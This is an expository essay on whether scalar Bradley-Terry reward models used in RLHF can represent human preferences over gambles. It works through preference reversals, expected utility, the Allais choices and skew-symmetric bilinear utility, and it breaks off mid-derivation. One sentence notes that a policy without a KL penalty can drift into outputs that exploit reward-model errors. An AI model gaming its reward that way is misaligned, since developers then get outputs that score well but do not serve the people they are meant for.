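# Can a scalar reward model represent pairwise preferences over uncertain outcomes?

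## Gambles, certainty equivalents and reward models

A reward model is a function, in practice a neural network, that takes one output of an AI system and returns one number as a measure of its quality. Developers fit it to people's choices between pairs of outputs, then train the system to produce outputs that score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It assumes that a choice between two things reflects a value that each of them has on its own. Economists and psychologists were disputing this assumption long before language models existed, and much of their evidence comes from choices between gambles.

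In *Nonlinear Preference and Utility Theory*, Fishburn (1988) reports trying an example informally on several groups. One gamble, p, pays $30 with probability 0.9 and nothing otherwise. The other, q, pays $100 with probability 0.3 and nothing otherwise. The majority response was to prefer p but to value it at about $25 in sure money and q at about $27. Fishburn gives no head count, so the example doesn't show how common this pattern is. Controlled experiments have found the pattern since 1971. In one reported in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024), participants favoured low-risk lotteries when choosing directly but high-risk ones when giving sure-money valuations.

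### The terms, worked on the example

A lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes. Fishburn's gambles are lotteries over sums of money. A sure outcome, such as a guaranteed $26, is a lottery in which one outcome has probability 1. The notation p ≻ q means that a person strictly prefers p to q. A person is indifferent between p and q if they strictly prefer neither.

Preferences form a weak order when strict preference is asymmetric (nobody prefers p to q and also q to p) and both strict preference and indifference are transitive. Fishburn uses an equivalent condition that is easier to check: if p ≻ q, then any third lottery is worse than p, better than q, or both.

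The certainty equivalent of a lottery p, written c(p), is the sure amount that a person finds as good as p. Fishburn treats it as a selling price, the least money the owner would accept for the lottery. A preference reversal occurs when a person prefers p to q (p ≻ q) but sets a lower price on p (c(p) < c(q)). Most responses to Fishburn's example show this reversal.

Now take $26 for certain as the third lottery. A person who would sell p for $25 but would not sell q for less than $27 prefers $26 to p and q to $26. So $26 is neither worse than p nor better than q, and the preferences are not a weak order. They form a cycle, p ≻ q ≻ $26 ≻ p. Fishburn gives the general version of the argument, which assumes only that more money is better and that the two prices differ.

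A gap of two dollars should count for little, because people do not know their own certainty equivalents to the dollar. Fishburn imagines someone who finds an even chance of $0 or $1,000 exactly as good as $367, and also exactly as good as $366, but prefers $367 to $366. These preferences violate the transitivity of indifference, but we learn very little from that about the person's values. A reversal is more interesting to the extent that it is systematic, with prices departing from choices in the same direction across many people.

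Fishburn also separates reversals by size. In his example, p pays at most $30, and the price of q is below that. He calls this a weak reversal and sees nothing unreasonable in it. In a strong reversal, someone would price q at $30 or more and still choose p. He rejects this as unreasonable, because a person who refuses a sure $30 for q has no reason to swap q for a lottery that pays at most $30.

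### How a scalar reward model is trained

Reward models are trained on comparisons between outputs. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on the answers of many language models. A user asked who the president of South Africa is. One model answered Jacob Zuma. Another answered Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change, so the user should check a recent source. The rater preferred the Ramaphosa answer. The training data includes the prompt x, the preferred output y_w and the other output y_l, but no score for either output and no record of how strong the preference was.

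Developers often build the scoring network by replacing the final layer of a pretrained language model with one that returns a single number. LLaMA 7B, a mid-sized open model, represents a prompt and its output internally as a list of 4,096 numbers. The new layer can be as simple as a weighted sum of that list. The result is r(x, y), a reward for output y given prompt x.

The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, links these rewards to the labels:

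P(a rater prefers y_w to y_l) = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the network to minimise the average of −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) over all the comparisons, which makes the observed labels as probable as possible. If the network scores one output 1 point above another, that comparison adds 0.31 to the total loss when the label agrees and 1.31 when it doesn't. The method can therefore handle disagreement among raters. If they split 73 to 27 on some pair, a gap of 1 is the best fit for that pair.

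Only differences in reward have meaning in this set-up, since adding 10 to every reward leaves every probability unchanged. The network scores each output separately, and the training code compares two outputs only by subtracting one score from the other. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) compares the scores to Elo ratings, which give each chess player one number and predict results from the difference between two players' numbers.

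Once trained, the reward model takes the place of the human rater. The AI system being trained is a policy, a probability distribution π(y | x) over outputs for each prompt, and developers adjust it to maximise

expected r(x, y) − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The expectation runs over prompts and over outputs drawn from the policy. The second term penalizes the policy for moving away from a reference policy, usually the same model before this stage. The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far the policy has moved, and τ sets the strength of the penalty. Liu and colleagues explain that without the penalty, the policy can drift into outputs that exploit the reward model's errors.

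The best policy under this objective multiplies the reference probability of each output by e^(r/τ) and rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, derives this for a reward equal to the probability that an output is acceptable, and the same algebra works for any reward. If the reference policy splits evenly between two outputs whose rewards differ by 1, the trained policy gives the higher-reward output a probability of 73% when τ = 1 and 98% when τ = 0.25. The policy therefore depends on the size of a reward gap as well as its sign. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) makes the related point that errors which look minor in the reward model can grow large in the policy.

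Developers fit the reward to predict choices between pairs, but then train an agent to maximize the average reward. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this mismatch may lead to suboptimal policies. Scalar Bradley-Terry reward models are still the standard interface in RLHF, according to *Open Rubric System* (2026), which proposes a different one.

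### Where the uncertainty sits

"Uncertain output" can mean that the output describes a gamble. A language model asked for a treatment plan may recommend an operation that usually works but sometimes fails. The text is fixed, but the patient's outcome is a lottery, so a rater comparing two such plans is in much the same position as the people Fishburn asked to choose between p and q.

Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026) give a more literal example of a lottery in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*. They simulate a robot that moves among pedestrians and chooses among seven actions, such as slowing down or turning left. They run each action 50 times in each scene and record how close the robot came to people, how far it made them deviate, how much progress it made, how smooth its path was and how often it collided. Those 50 results are the action's lottery. Tung, Wu and colleagues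 observe that standard preference queries often show raters a single fixed trajectory for each option, which hides the lottery.

"Uncertain output" can also mean that the policy itself is random. A language model may write two different answers to the same prompt, so choosing a policy means choosing a lottery over answers. Gans, writing for economists, calls the training objective a "regularised expected-utility problem over choice probabilities". Raters usually compare two finished answers, and nobody asks them which lottery they would prefer. *The Sign Estimator* (2025), which studies policies chosen in this way, states that its utilities apply to deterministic outcomes, not lotteries.

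The difference matters in practice when, for example, one policy always writes a decent summary and another writes a brilliant one three times in ten and a useless one otherwise. Raters who see single draws label individual summaries, and those labels don't directly show which policy the raters would rather depend on. Inferring that preference requires a rule for combining the labels. Munos and colleagues use the average probability that a draw from one policy beats a draw from the other, while the standard training objective uses average reward. Both kinds of uncertainty can occur together, as when a random policy writes plans that may themselves fail.

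### What "scalar" can mean

In the looser sense, a scalar utility is any function U that gives each lottery one number, with U(p) > U(q) exactly when p ≻ q. The stricter sense also requires this number to be an expectation. Each outcome x has a utility u(x), and the value of a lottery is the probability-weighted average of those utilities, U(p) = Σ p(x)u(x).

The stricter sense is older. Fishburn recounts how the Swiss mathematician Gabriel Cramer proposed in 1728 that people value a gamble by the average of the square root of its payoffs. Tung and colleagues use an example of the looser sense, cumulative prospect theory. This formula from behavioural economics transforms both the payoffs and the probabilities before combining them, and gives rare events more weight than their probabilities warrant. They put either kind of value into the same Bradley-Terry formula, so the probability of choosing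 action A over action B depends on the difference in their values, V(A) − V(B), whether or not V is an expectation.

The table below applies these rules to Fishburn's two lotteries. In the prospect-theory row, payoffs are in dollars, the reference point is zero, and the parameters are the milder of the two sets in Tung and colleagues' simulations.

| Rule | Sure value of p ($30 at 0.9) | Sure value of q ($100 at 0.3) | Lottery chosen |
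|---|---|---|---|
| Average payoff | $27.00 | $30.00 | q |
| Average square root (Cramer) | $24.30 | $9.00 | p |
| Cumulative prospect theory | about $22.50 | about $28.00 | q |
| Majority response in Fishburn's groups | about $25 | about $27 | p |

The three formulas differ in almost every other respect, but under each of them the preferred lottery is the one with the higher price, whereas the people chose the lottery they had priced lower.

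In the looser sense of "scalar", a reward model can represent someone's preferences among descriptions of gambles if there is a way to assign one number to each description so that the preferred one always has the higher number. A reward model that reads the whole description can use any such assignment, and its training doesn't require the number to be an average over the possible outcomes. If no such assignment exists, training will still produce a number for every description, and the remaining questions are which numbers it produces and which of the person's choices they fail to match.

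In the stricter sense, the model must assign a reward to each outcome, such as cured or not cured, or collision or no collision, so that the probability-weighted average of these rewards ranks the gambles as the person does. A developer needs this whenever they plan to learn rewards for outcomes and then compute the value of a risky action from its probabilities.

The training objective scores a random policy by its expected reward, so it already averages over outcomes and gives each policy one number. This does not settle whether ranking policies by that number matches people's preferences between policies, or which comparisons would count as evidence of those preferences.

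## When a single utility number is enough

If a function U gives each lottery one number, and U(p) > U(q) exactly when p ≻ q, then preferences must have two properties. First, nobody prefers p to q and also q to p, because U(p) cannot be both larger and smaller than U(q). Second, if p ≻ q, then for any third lottery r, either p ≻ r or r ≻ q, because U(r) is either below U(p) or at least U(p) and therefore above U(q). These two properties define a weak order, so a person whose preferences are not a weak order has no scalar utility, in either the looser or the stricter sense.

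The converse holds for any set of alternatives that can be put in a list, even an endless one. *An Elementary Proof That Well-Behaved Utility Functions Exist* (Voorneveld and Weibull, 2016) gives a simple construction. The first item on the list gets a weight of 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8, and so on. The utility of an item is the total weight of everything that is no better than it, including the item itself. Suppose the list runs a, b, c, and the person prefers b to c and c to a. Then u(a) = 1/2, u(c) = 1/2 + 1/8 = 5/8, and u(b) = 7/8. A better item's total includes all the weight in a worse item's total, plus at least its own weight, so its utility is always higher.

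If a person's preferences over text descriptions of gambles form a weak order, a reward model that reads text can in principle represent them with a single number per description, giving higher numbers to preferred gambles. Such numbers exist because each description has finite length and uses a finite vocabulary, so all possible descriptions can be put in one infinite list. This doesn't guarantee that a neural network can learn the numbers.

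### What continuity adds

Lotteries cannot all be put on a list, even an infinite one, because a probability can be any number between 0 and 1. For sets this large, a weak order is not enough to guarantee a utility function. Varma (1989) complains in *Where Utility Functions Do Not Exist* that finance textbooks wrongly claim that a utility function exists whenever a person can compare all the alternatives and does so transitively.

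The standard counterexample is a lexicographic preference, which works like the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters match. Imagine someone who ranks gambles by the chance that somebody dies, and looks at the average payoff only to break ties. These preferences form a weak order. For each probability h below 1, compare two lotteries:

- A(h): a death with probability h, otherwise $1.
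- B(h): a death with probability h, otherwise $0.

The person prefers A(h) to B(h), so a scalar utility U must leave a gap between U(B(h)) and U(A(h)). The gaps for different values of h cannot overlap, because every lottery with a lower chance of death ranks above every lottery with a higher one. Each gap contains a fraction, so every h would need a different fraction. No such U exists, because there are uncountably many values of h between 0 and 1 but only countably many fractions.

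Voorneveld and Weibull take the exact requirement from the economist Jean-Yves Jaffray. A transitive ranking of all the alternatives has a utility function if and only if some countable set D (one whose members can be listed) separates every strict preference. This means that whenever x ≻ y, D contains two alternatives d ≻ d′ such that x is at least as good as d and d′ is at least as good as y. In the example, any alternative that ranks between A(h) and B(h) has the same chance of death, h. D would therefore need different members for every h, which would make it uncountable.

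The counting argument does not apply to written descriptions, since they can mention only countably many values of h. But scores that represent these preferences must still jump as h changes. If a model's score changes smoothly with the stated risk of death, the score of A(h′) approaches the score of A(h) as h′ shrinks towards h. A(h′) must score below B(h) whenever h′ is even slightly larger than h, so A(h) cannot score above B(h), even though the person prefers A(h). A smooth scalar score will therefore sometimes favour more money over a lower risk of death, however steeply it penalises the risk.

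Expected utility theory rules out such preferences with a continuity axiom. If p ≻ q ≻ r, then some mixture of p and r is better than q, and some other mixture of p and r is worse than q. The lexicographic person violates this axiom when p is $1, q is $0 and r is a death, because any chance of r makes the mixture worse than q. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) develops a theory of rewards for AI agents that face an outcome of this kind. In its example, an agent moves between coloured states for four steps, and leaving some of them carries a 10% chance of an unsafe event. The best policy gives up a high reward in one state to lower that risk, but goes for the reward in another state where both directions are equally safe. The theory relies on a theorem that Melvin Hausner proved in 1954. Preferences that satisfy every axiom of expected utility except continuity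 can still be represented by expected utility, but each outcome needs a list of numbers, and two lotteries are ranked by the first number in the list on which their expected values differ.

It is doubtful that people often have preferences that violate continuity. Fishburn gives the example of a person who may refuse any chance of execution, however small, to win $2 instead of $1, but he adds that there is almost no experimental evidence of continuity failing. People also drive across town to save a few dollars, even though driving carries some risk of death. Absolute priority for safety is more plausible as a rule imposed by a designer than as a preference held by raters.

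### The certainty equivalent as a utility

Lotteries over money allow a more direct test. Assume that more money is always better and that every lottery p has exactly one certainty equivalent c(p). Then c is a scalar utility if and only if the preferences form a weak order.

The assumption about certainty equivalents serves as a continuity condition. The person with lexicographic preferences violates it, because for them no sum of money is exactly as good as a gamble with a 1% chance of a death and $1 otherwise.

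Suppose first that the preferences form a weak order. Then swapping a lottery for an equally good one doesn't change how it compares with any other lottery. If p is as good as q, and q ≻ r, the condition for a weak order implies that q ≻ p or p ≻ r. Since p is not worse than q, p ≻ r. The same argument shows that if r ≻ q, then r ≻ p. We can therefore swap any lotteries p and q for their certainty equivalents, c(p) and c(q), so p ≻ q exactly when c(p) ≻ c(q). Since more money is better, this holds exactly when c(p) > c(q), so the certainty equivalents rank the lotteries in the same order as the person does.

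For the other direction, suppose that c(p) > c(q) exactly when p ≻ q. Then c is a scalar utility, so the preferences form a weak order by the argument at the start of this section's proof. That argument uses the fact that when one number is larger than another, any third number is below the larger or above the smaller.

Fishburn uses the first half to show that a weak order excludes preference reversals. Together, the two halves give the stronger result that if someone's certainty equivalents fail to match their choices, no other scalar utility function can represent those choices either. Any such function would make the preferences a weak order, and the certainty equivalents would then match the choices.

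A person's choices can fail to match their certainty equivalents without a reversal. Suppose a person prefers p to q, but $26 is the certainty equivalent of both. This is not a reversal, since c(p) is not below c(q), and the three comparisons contain no cycle of strict preferences. But no scalar utility can represent them, because it would have to satisfy both U(p) = U($26) = U(q) and U(p) > U(q). The same problem arises if the person is indifferent between p and q but values p at $25 and q at $27. In both cases indifference is not transitive.

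A small change in payoffs usually turns such a case into a true reversal. Suppose that small changes move certainty equivalents only slightly and do not overturn strict preferences. If p ≻ q and both have a certainty equivalent of $26, subtracting a tiny amount from every payoff of p leaves p preferred but lowers its certainty equivalent below $26. If p and q are equally good but p has the lower certainty equivalent, adding a tiny amount to every payoff of p makes p preferred, while its certainty equivalent stays below that of q.

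Nakamura (2000), in *Totally Convex Preferences for Gambles*, proves a related result that does not depend on money. He assumes a form of continuity, and that a lottery better than two others is better than any mixture of them, with matching conditions for "worse than" and "as good as". If no lottery is exactly as good as every other lottery, then ruling out cycles of three strict preferences is enough to make indifference transitive.

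In real data, a tie in price is weak evidence. People round to the nearest dollar, and the person in Fishburn's example finds one gamble exactly as good as $366 and also as good as $367, so a single exact certainty equivalent is an idealisation.

### The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

A certainty equivalent ranks lotteries but does not show how a lottery's value depends on its outcomes. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave conditions under which that value is an average. Fishburn presents a later, simpler form of these conditions with three axioms. Here λp + (1 − λ)r is the lottery that gives p with probability λ and r otherwise.

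1. Order: the preferences form a weak order.
2. Independence: if p ≻ q, then λp + (1 − λ)r ≻ λq + (1 − λ)r for every lottery r and every λ strictly between 0 and 1.
3. Continuity: if p ≻ q ≻ r, then some mixture of p and r is better than q and some other mixture of p and r is worse than q.

The theorem states that these axioms hold if and only if each outcome x has a utility u(x) such that

p ≻ q exactly when Σ p(x)u(x) > Σ q(x)u(x).

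This form applies to lotteries with finitely many outcomes. Lotteries with infinitely many need further axioms.

The proof first assumes that there is a best lottery b and a worst lottery z. By independence, a mixture of b and z gets better as the probability of b rises. By continuity, each lottery r is exactly as good as one such mixture, and the utility of r, written f(r), is the probability of b in that mixture. If f(r) = 0.6 and f(s) = 0.2, then by independence an even chance of r or s is as good as an even chance of their matching mixtures, which gives b with probability 0.4, the average of 0.6 and 0.2. Repeating this step for all the outcomes of a lottery shows that its utility is the probability-weighted average of their utilities. If there is no best or worst lottery, Fishburn applies the same argument between pairs of lotteries and combines the results.

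So order and continuity give each lottery a number, and independence turns that number into an average, as the stricter sense of "scalar" requires.

The utilities in the theorem are unique up to scale and origin. If u works, au + b also works for any positive a and any b, and no other function does. A scalar utility in the looser sense is much less constrained, since any increasing function of it ranks the lotteries the same way. Cramer's square-root rule shows the difference. Dollars and square roots of dollars rank sure sums the same way, but average dollars favour the 30% chance of $100, while average square roots favour the 90% chance of $30. The spacing between values of u therefore matters for choices under risk. If u($0) = 0 and u($100) = 1, and a person finds $40 as good as an even chance of $100 or nothing, then u($40) = 1/2.

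The gaps between Bradley-Terry rewards also matter, not just their order. Doubling all the rewards turns a predicted 73% preference for one outcome into 88%, so how often raters agree on a comparison fixes the scale. In the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, choices between gambles fix the gaps between utilities, and there is no random disagreement. Neither theory implies that the two sets of gaps match, so rewards that perfectly fit comparisons of sure outcomes may still rank lotteries wrongly when averaged over their outcomes.

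### The Allais choices

The usual argument for independence treats each mixture as a two-stage lottery. The first draw gives r with probability 1 − λ, whichever mixture the person chose. Their choice matters only if r does not come up, and then they face p or q. So if they prefer p to q, they should prefer the mixture that contains p.

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais published a pair of choices that put this argument under pressure. The first is between

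- $1 million for certain, and
- a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing.

The second is between

- an 11% chance of $1 million, otherwise nothing, and
- a 10% chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing.

Many people take the certain million in the first choice and the chance of $5 million in the second. Both choices offer the same trade, however. Moving from the safer lottery to the riskier one turns a 10% chance of $1 million into a 10% chance of $5 million, and turns a further 1% chance of $1 million into nothing. Under expected utility, this changes the value of the lottery by

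0.10 × [u($5M) − u($1M)] − 0.01 × [u($1M) − u($0)],

whatever else the lottery contains. A person with an expected utility who is not indifferent must accept the trade both times or refuse it both times.

The pattern also appears with smaller prizes. Fishburn reports an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky with 95 respondents. Given a choice between $3,000 for certain and an 80% chance of $4,000, 80% of respondents took the certain $3,000. Given a choice between a 25% chance of $3,000 and a 20% chance of $4,000, 65% took the chance of $4,000. More than half made both of these choices. Each option in the second choice is equivalent to a 25% chance of getting the corresponding option in the first and a 75% chance of getting nothing, so these answers violate independence.

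Another of their experiments concerns the two-stage argument. In one version, people chose between winning $30 if a marble drawn from a bag of 100 numbered marbles was 25 or lower, and winning $45 if it was 20 or lower. Most chose the $45 prize. In the other version, the game ended if the first draw was 75 or lower. Otherwise, people would get either $30 for certain or an 80% chance of $45, but they had to choose between these before the first draw. The overall chances were again 25% and 20%, but most people chose the $30.

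Allais thought that people respond to a lottery as a whole, and that breaking it into stages destroys this. Fishburn agrees when people see whole lotteries that do not depend on each other, but finds the independence axiom attractive when the payoff is settled in two stages. No theory of lotteries can account for the marble experiment, in which the same probabilities led to different choices. A reward model that takes the wording as input could score the two versions differently, but its scores would then apply to descriptions of lotteries rather than to the lotteries themselves.

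### Weighted utility

A scalar utility can still represent preferences that violate independence. Allais assumed that preferences over lotteries form a weak order and that one number per lottery can represent them. He denied only that this number is an average of the outcomes' utilities.

Weighted utility, which the economist Chew Soo Hong developed around 1980, shows how such a number can work. Each outcome has a value v(x) and a positive weight w(x), and the value of a lottery is

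V(p) = Σ p(x)w(x)v(x) / Σ p(x)w(x).

If all the weights are equal, they cancel and leave expected utility. In the notation of Nakamura, the value of a mixture is

V(λp + (1 − λ)q) = [λw(p)V(p) + (1 − λ)w(q)V(q)] / [λw(p) + (1 − λ)w(q)],

where w(p) is the average weight of the outcomes in p. With positive weights, the value of a mixture always lies between the values of its two parts.

The table is an original calculation that applies the formula to the Allais choices, using invented numbers. For $0, $1 million and $5 million, the values v are 0, 0.85 and 1, and the weights w are 3, 1 and 1. The weight of a sure outcome cancels, so a sure sum x is worth v(x). The last column converts the results to dollars by assuming that v is linear between $0 and $1 million.

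| Lottery | Σ pwv | Σ pw | V | Certainty equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1M for certain | 0.8500 | 1.00 | 0.850 | $1,000,000 |
| 10% $5M, 89% $1M, 1% nothing | 0.8565 | 1.02 | 0.840 | about $988,000 |
| 11% $1M, 89% nothing | 0.0935 | 2.78 | 0.0336 | about $39,600 |
| 10% $5M, 90% nothing | 0.1000 | 2.80 | 0.0357 | about $42,000 |

The safer lottery is preferred in the first choice and the riskier one in the second, as in the Allais pattern. In both choices, the preferred lottery also has the higher certainty equivalent, so there is no preference reversal.

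The formula works because the loss from ending up with nothing depends on the lottery a person starts from. In this theory, q beats p exactly when Σ q(x)w(x)[v(x) − V(p)] is positive, so w(x)[v(x) − V(p)] measures what outcome x contributes when q is compared with p. If the person starts with a certain million, the loss from falling to nothing is 3 × 0.85 = 2.55, and the gain from rising to $5 million is 0.15. The loss is 17 times the gain, but the trade offers only ten chances of the gain for every chance of the loss, so the person refuses it. If the person starts with an 11% chance of a million, the loss is about 0.92 and the gain is still 0.15. That ratio is about 6, so the person accepts. With equal weights, the ratio would be 5.7 in both choices, and the person would take the riskier lottery each time.

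The economist Mark Machina showed that something similar holds for a much wider class of theories. As Fishburn explains, if V changes smoothly with the probabilities, preferences near any given lottery approximately follow expected utility, but the utility function depends on the lottery. Outcome rewards fitted to comparisons among similar gambles could therefore predict preferences well for gambles like those and badly for others.

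Under weighted utility, each lottery needs only one number, V, but each outcome needs two. A reward model could therefore reproduce the table if it took the whole description of each lottery as input and returned V, but not if it gave $0, $1 million and $5 million one reward each and then averaged them.

The theory has limits of its own. Fishburn describes a person who gives three answers, none of which seems unreasonable:

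- Neither winning nor losing anything is as good as an even chance of winning $2,000 or losing $1,000.
- A 50% chance of winning $2,000, otherwise nothing, is as good as an 80% chance of winning $2,000 and a 20% chance of losing $1,000.
- A 50% chance of losing $1,000, otherwise nothing, is as good as a 70% chance of losing $1,000 and a 30% chance of winning $2,000.

Let v($0) = 0 and w($0) = 1. Given the first answer, the second requires the weights on the win and the loss to add up to 3, but the third requires them to add up to 4/3. No weighted utility can satisfy both. The answers are not intransitive, though, so some other scalar utility may still fit them.

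### Rank-dependent utility and cumulative prospect theory

A different approach keeps one utility per outcome and changes the probabilities. The obvious way is to replace each probability with a subjective weight, so that a lottery is worth Σ τ(p(x))u(x), but this can favor the clearly worse option. Suppose τ(0.5) = 0.45 and u($0) = 0. An even chance of $100 or $101 is then worth about 10% less than u($100), so the person would take $100 for certain over a gamble that never pays less and may pay more.

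Rank-dependent utility, which the economist John Quiggin proposed in 1982, avoids this by transforming the probability of getting at least a certain amount. Let X be the payoff of the lottery, with possible values x₁ < x₂ < … < xₙ. Then

V(p) = Σ u(xᵢ) × [τ(P(X ≥ xᵢ)) − τ(P(X > xᵢ))].

The function τ never decreases, with τ(0) = 0 and τ(1) = 1. The terms in square brackets add up to 1, so the value of an even chance of $100 or $101 always falls between u($100) and u($101).

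This formula also produces the Allais pattern. In another invented example, nothing, $1 million and $5 million have utilities of 0, 1 and 1.2, and τ(0.10) = 0.15, τ(0.11) = 0.16 and τ(0.99) = 0.95. In the first choice, the certain million is worth 1 and the alternative lottery is worth (0.95 − 0.15) × 1 + 0.15 × 1.2 = 0.98. In the second, the safer lottery is worth 0.16 and the riskier one 0.18. The pattern is possible only if 1 − τ(0.99) exceeds τ(0.11) − τ(0.10), which means that going from a 99% chance to certainty must count for more than going from 10% to 11%. Psychologists call this the certainty effect.

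Fishburn doubts that people would satisfy the axiom behind rank-dependent utility. He considers four equally likely outcomes: losing $1,000, no change, winning $2,000 and winning $2,002. A person can value these in two steps, by valuing two pairs of outcomes and then combining those values. The axiom requires the final value to be the same however the outcomes are paired. Someone might value an even chance of the two lowest outcomes at −$300 and an even chance of the two highest at $2,001. They might then value an even chance of those two amounts at $600. If they instead paired the $1,000 loss with the $2,000 win, and no change with the $2,002 win, they might value the pairs at $200 and $900, and an even chance of those two amounts at $450, which would violate the axiom.

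Cumulative prospect theory, which Tversky and Kahneman published in 1992, applies the same idea separately to gains and losses around a reference point:

V(p) = Σ over gains of v(xᵢ) × [τ⁺(P(X ≥ xᵢ)) − τ⁺(P(X > xᵢ))]
 + Σ over losses of v(xᵢ) × [τ⁻(P(X ≤ xᵢ)) − τ⁻(P(X < xᵢ))].

Here xᵢ is a change from the reference point, v(0) = 0, and v is typically steeper for losses than for gains. The formula accumulates probabilities from the largest gain downwards and from the worst loss upwards. If a lottery involves only gains, the formula is rank-dependent utility with v in place of u, so the invented example above applies unchanged.

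This single number depends on the reference point. In an experiment that Fishburn recounts, Tversky and Kahneman asked 126 people to imagine being $300 richer and then to choose between a sure gain of $100 and an even chance of gaining $200 or nothing. Of these, 72% took the sure gain. Another 128 people imagined being $500 richer and chose between a sure loss of $100 and an even chance of losing $200 or nothing, and 64% took the gamble. Both groups were choosing between ending up $400 richer and an even chance of ending up $300 or $500 richer. Cumulative prospect theory gives every lottery one value when the reference point is fixed, but if the wording moves the reference point, the same final positions can have two different values.

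### Why a true reversal needs intransitive preferences

Under weighted utility, rank-dependent utility and cumulative prospect theory with a fixed reference point, p ≻ q exactly when V(p) > V(q), so preferences form a weak order. If more money is better and every lottery has one certainty equivalent, then p ≻ q implies c(p) > c(q) by the earlier proof. This also follows directly from the formulas, because a lottery has the same value as its certainty equivalent and more money has a higher value.

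Violating independence therefore does not by itself imply a true reversal. Someone who makes the Allais choices may still have a scalar utility over lotteries, which a reward model could represent by scoring the description of each lottery as a whole. Their choices are evidence against averaging a reward over outcomes. But someone who prefers p to q while c(p) < c(q) has cyclic preferences, which no scalar utility can reproduce, whether or not it averages over outcomes.

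This applies to certainty equivalents, which may differ from the prices that people state in an experiment. The economists Edi Karni and Zvi Safra used rank-dependent utility to argue that, because of this difference, observed reversals might be compatible with transitive preferences.

If the reversals are real, we have to give up transitivity. Brandl and Brandt (2017) point out in *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* that skew-symmetric utility requires neither transitivity nor independence. In 1988 most theorists still treated transitivity as a basic requirement of rational choice, and Fishburn described his own willingness to abandon it as a minority position.

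## Skew-symmetric utility and how it produces reversals

A theory that allows true reversals cannot give each lottery a number of its own. Skew-symmetric bilinear (SSB) utility gives a number to each ordered pair of lotteries instead. In a later survey, Fishburn credits the idea to the French mathematician Germain Kreweras, who described it in 1961. The function φ(p, q) is positive when the person prefers p to q, negative when they prefer q to p, and zero when they are indifferent. It also has the two properties in its name:

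- Skew-symmetry: φ(q, p) = −φ(p, q). Swapping the two lotteries changes only the sign, so φ(p, p) = 0.
- Bilinearity: φ is linear in each lottery. For example, φ(λp + (1 − λ)r, q) = λφ(p, q) + (1 − λ)φ(r, q).

Any lottery with finitely many outcomes is a mixture of sure outcomes. Applying linearity first to p and then to q therefore gives

φ(p, q) = Σₓ Σᵧ p(x)q(y)φ(x, y).

φ(p, q) is the average of φ(x, y) when x is drawn from lottery p and y is drawn independently from lottery q. The scores for pairs of sure outcomes therefore determine every comparison between lotteries.

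Most of the restriction on preferences comes from requiring φ to be bilinear. Without bilinearity, we could represent any preferences by setting φ(p, q) to 1 when p is better, −1 when q is better, and 0 otherwise. Requiring continuity instead would not restrict preferences much. Aguiar, Hjertstrand and colleagues (2020), in *A Rationalization of the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference*, cite the economist Wayne Shafer's 1974 result that a skew-symmetric function can represent any continuous preferences over bundles of goods, as long as the preferences rank every pair.

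### Fishburn's axioms and theorem

Fishburn derives SSB utility from three axioms. Here p ~ q means the person is indifferent between p and q, and λ is any number strictly between 0 and 1.

1. Continuity: if p ≻ q ≻ r, then q ~ αp + (1 − α)r for some α strictly between 0 and 1.
2. Convexity: if p ≻ q and p is at least as good as r, then p ≻ λq + (1 − λ)r. If q ≻ p and r is at least as good as p, then λq + (1 − λ)r ≻ p. If p ~ q and p ~ r, then p ~ λq + (1 − λ)r.
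3. Symmetry: suppose that p ≻ q ≻ r, p ≻ r and q ~ ½p + ½r. Then λp + (1 − λ)r ~ ½p + ½q exactly when λr + (1 − λ)p ~ ½r + ½q.

Under continuity, some mixture of a better and a worse lottery is exactly as good as the one in between. Under convexity, a lottery that is better than two others is also better than any mixture of them, and the same holds for "worse than" and "as good as". Convexity is weaker than independence, which involves mixing a third lottery into both sides of a comparison.

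Symmetry applies when q is as good as an even chance of p or r. The axiom then lets us swap p and r. If an even chance of p or q is as good as an 80% chance of p and a 20% chance of r, then an even chance of r or q must be as good as an 80% chance of r and a 20% chance of p.

None of the axioms requires transitivity. Fishburn proved that the axioms hold if and only if there is an SSB function φ with p ≻ q exactly when φ(p, q) > 0. This function is unique up to a positive factor. We can double every value of φ, but we can't add a constant, because φ(p, p) must stay at zero.

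The proof starts by fixing one lottery r that is neither the best nor the worst. Continuity and convexity are enough to give a linear function v_r(p), which is positive when p is better than r and negative when it is worse. The scale of each v_r is arbitrary, and symmetry makes it possible to choose the scales so that v_r(p) = −v_p(r). If three lotteries form a cycle, continuity and convexity already imply symmetry among their mixtures, so the symmetry axiom adds a restriction only where there is no cycle.

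Ratios of φ are meaningful because the scale has a fixed zero. If φ(p, q) is twice φ(q, r), and both are positive, then q is as good as a one-third chance of p and a two-thirds chance of r. Fishburn warns that these numbers only summarise choices among mixtures and do not measure how strongly the person prefers p to q.

Symmetry is the easiest axiom to doubt. The person's three answers about winning $2,000 or losing $1,000, which ruled out weighted utility, also rule out SSB utility. Write W for the win, L for the loss and 0 for no change. The first answer, that no change is as good as an even chance of W or L, implies φ(W, 0) = φ(0, L). The second answer then requires φ(W, L) to be 3 times φ(W, 0), but the third requires it to be 4/3 times φ(W, 0). Fishburn finds nothing unreasonable in these answers, so by his own judgment SSB utility is too narrow to represent some reasonable people's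 preferences.

### When the pair function reduces to one number per lottery

Suppose that φ(x, y) = u(x) − u(y) for every pair of outcomes. The double sum splits into two parts, and

φ(p, q) = Σ p(x)u(x) − Σ q(y)u(y).

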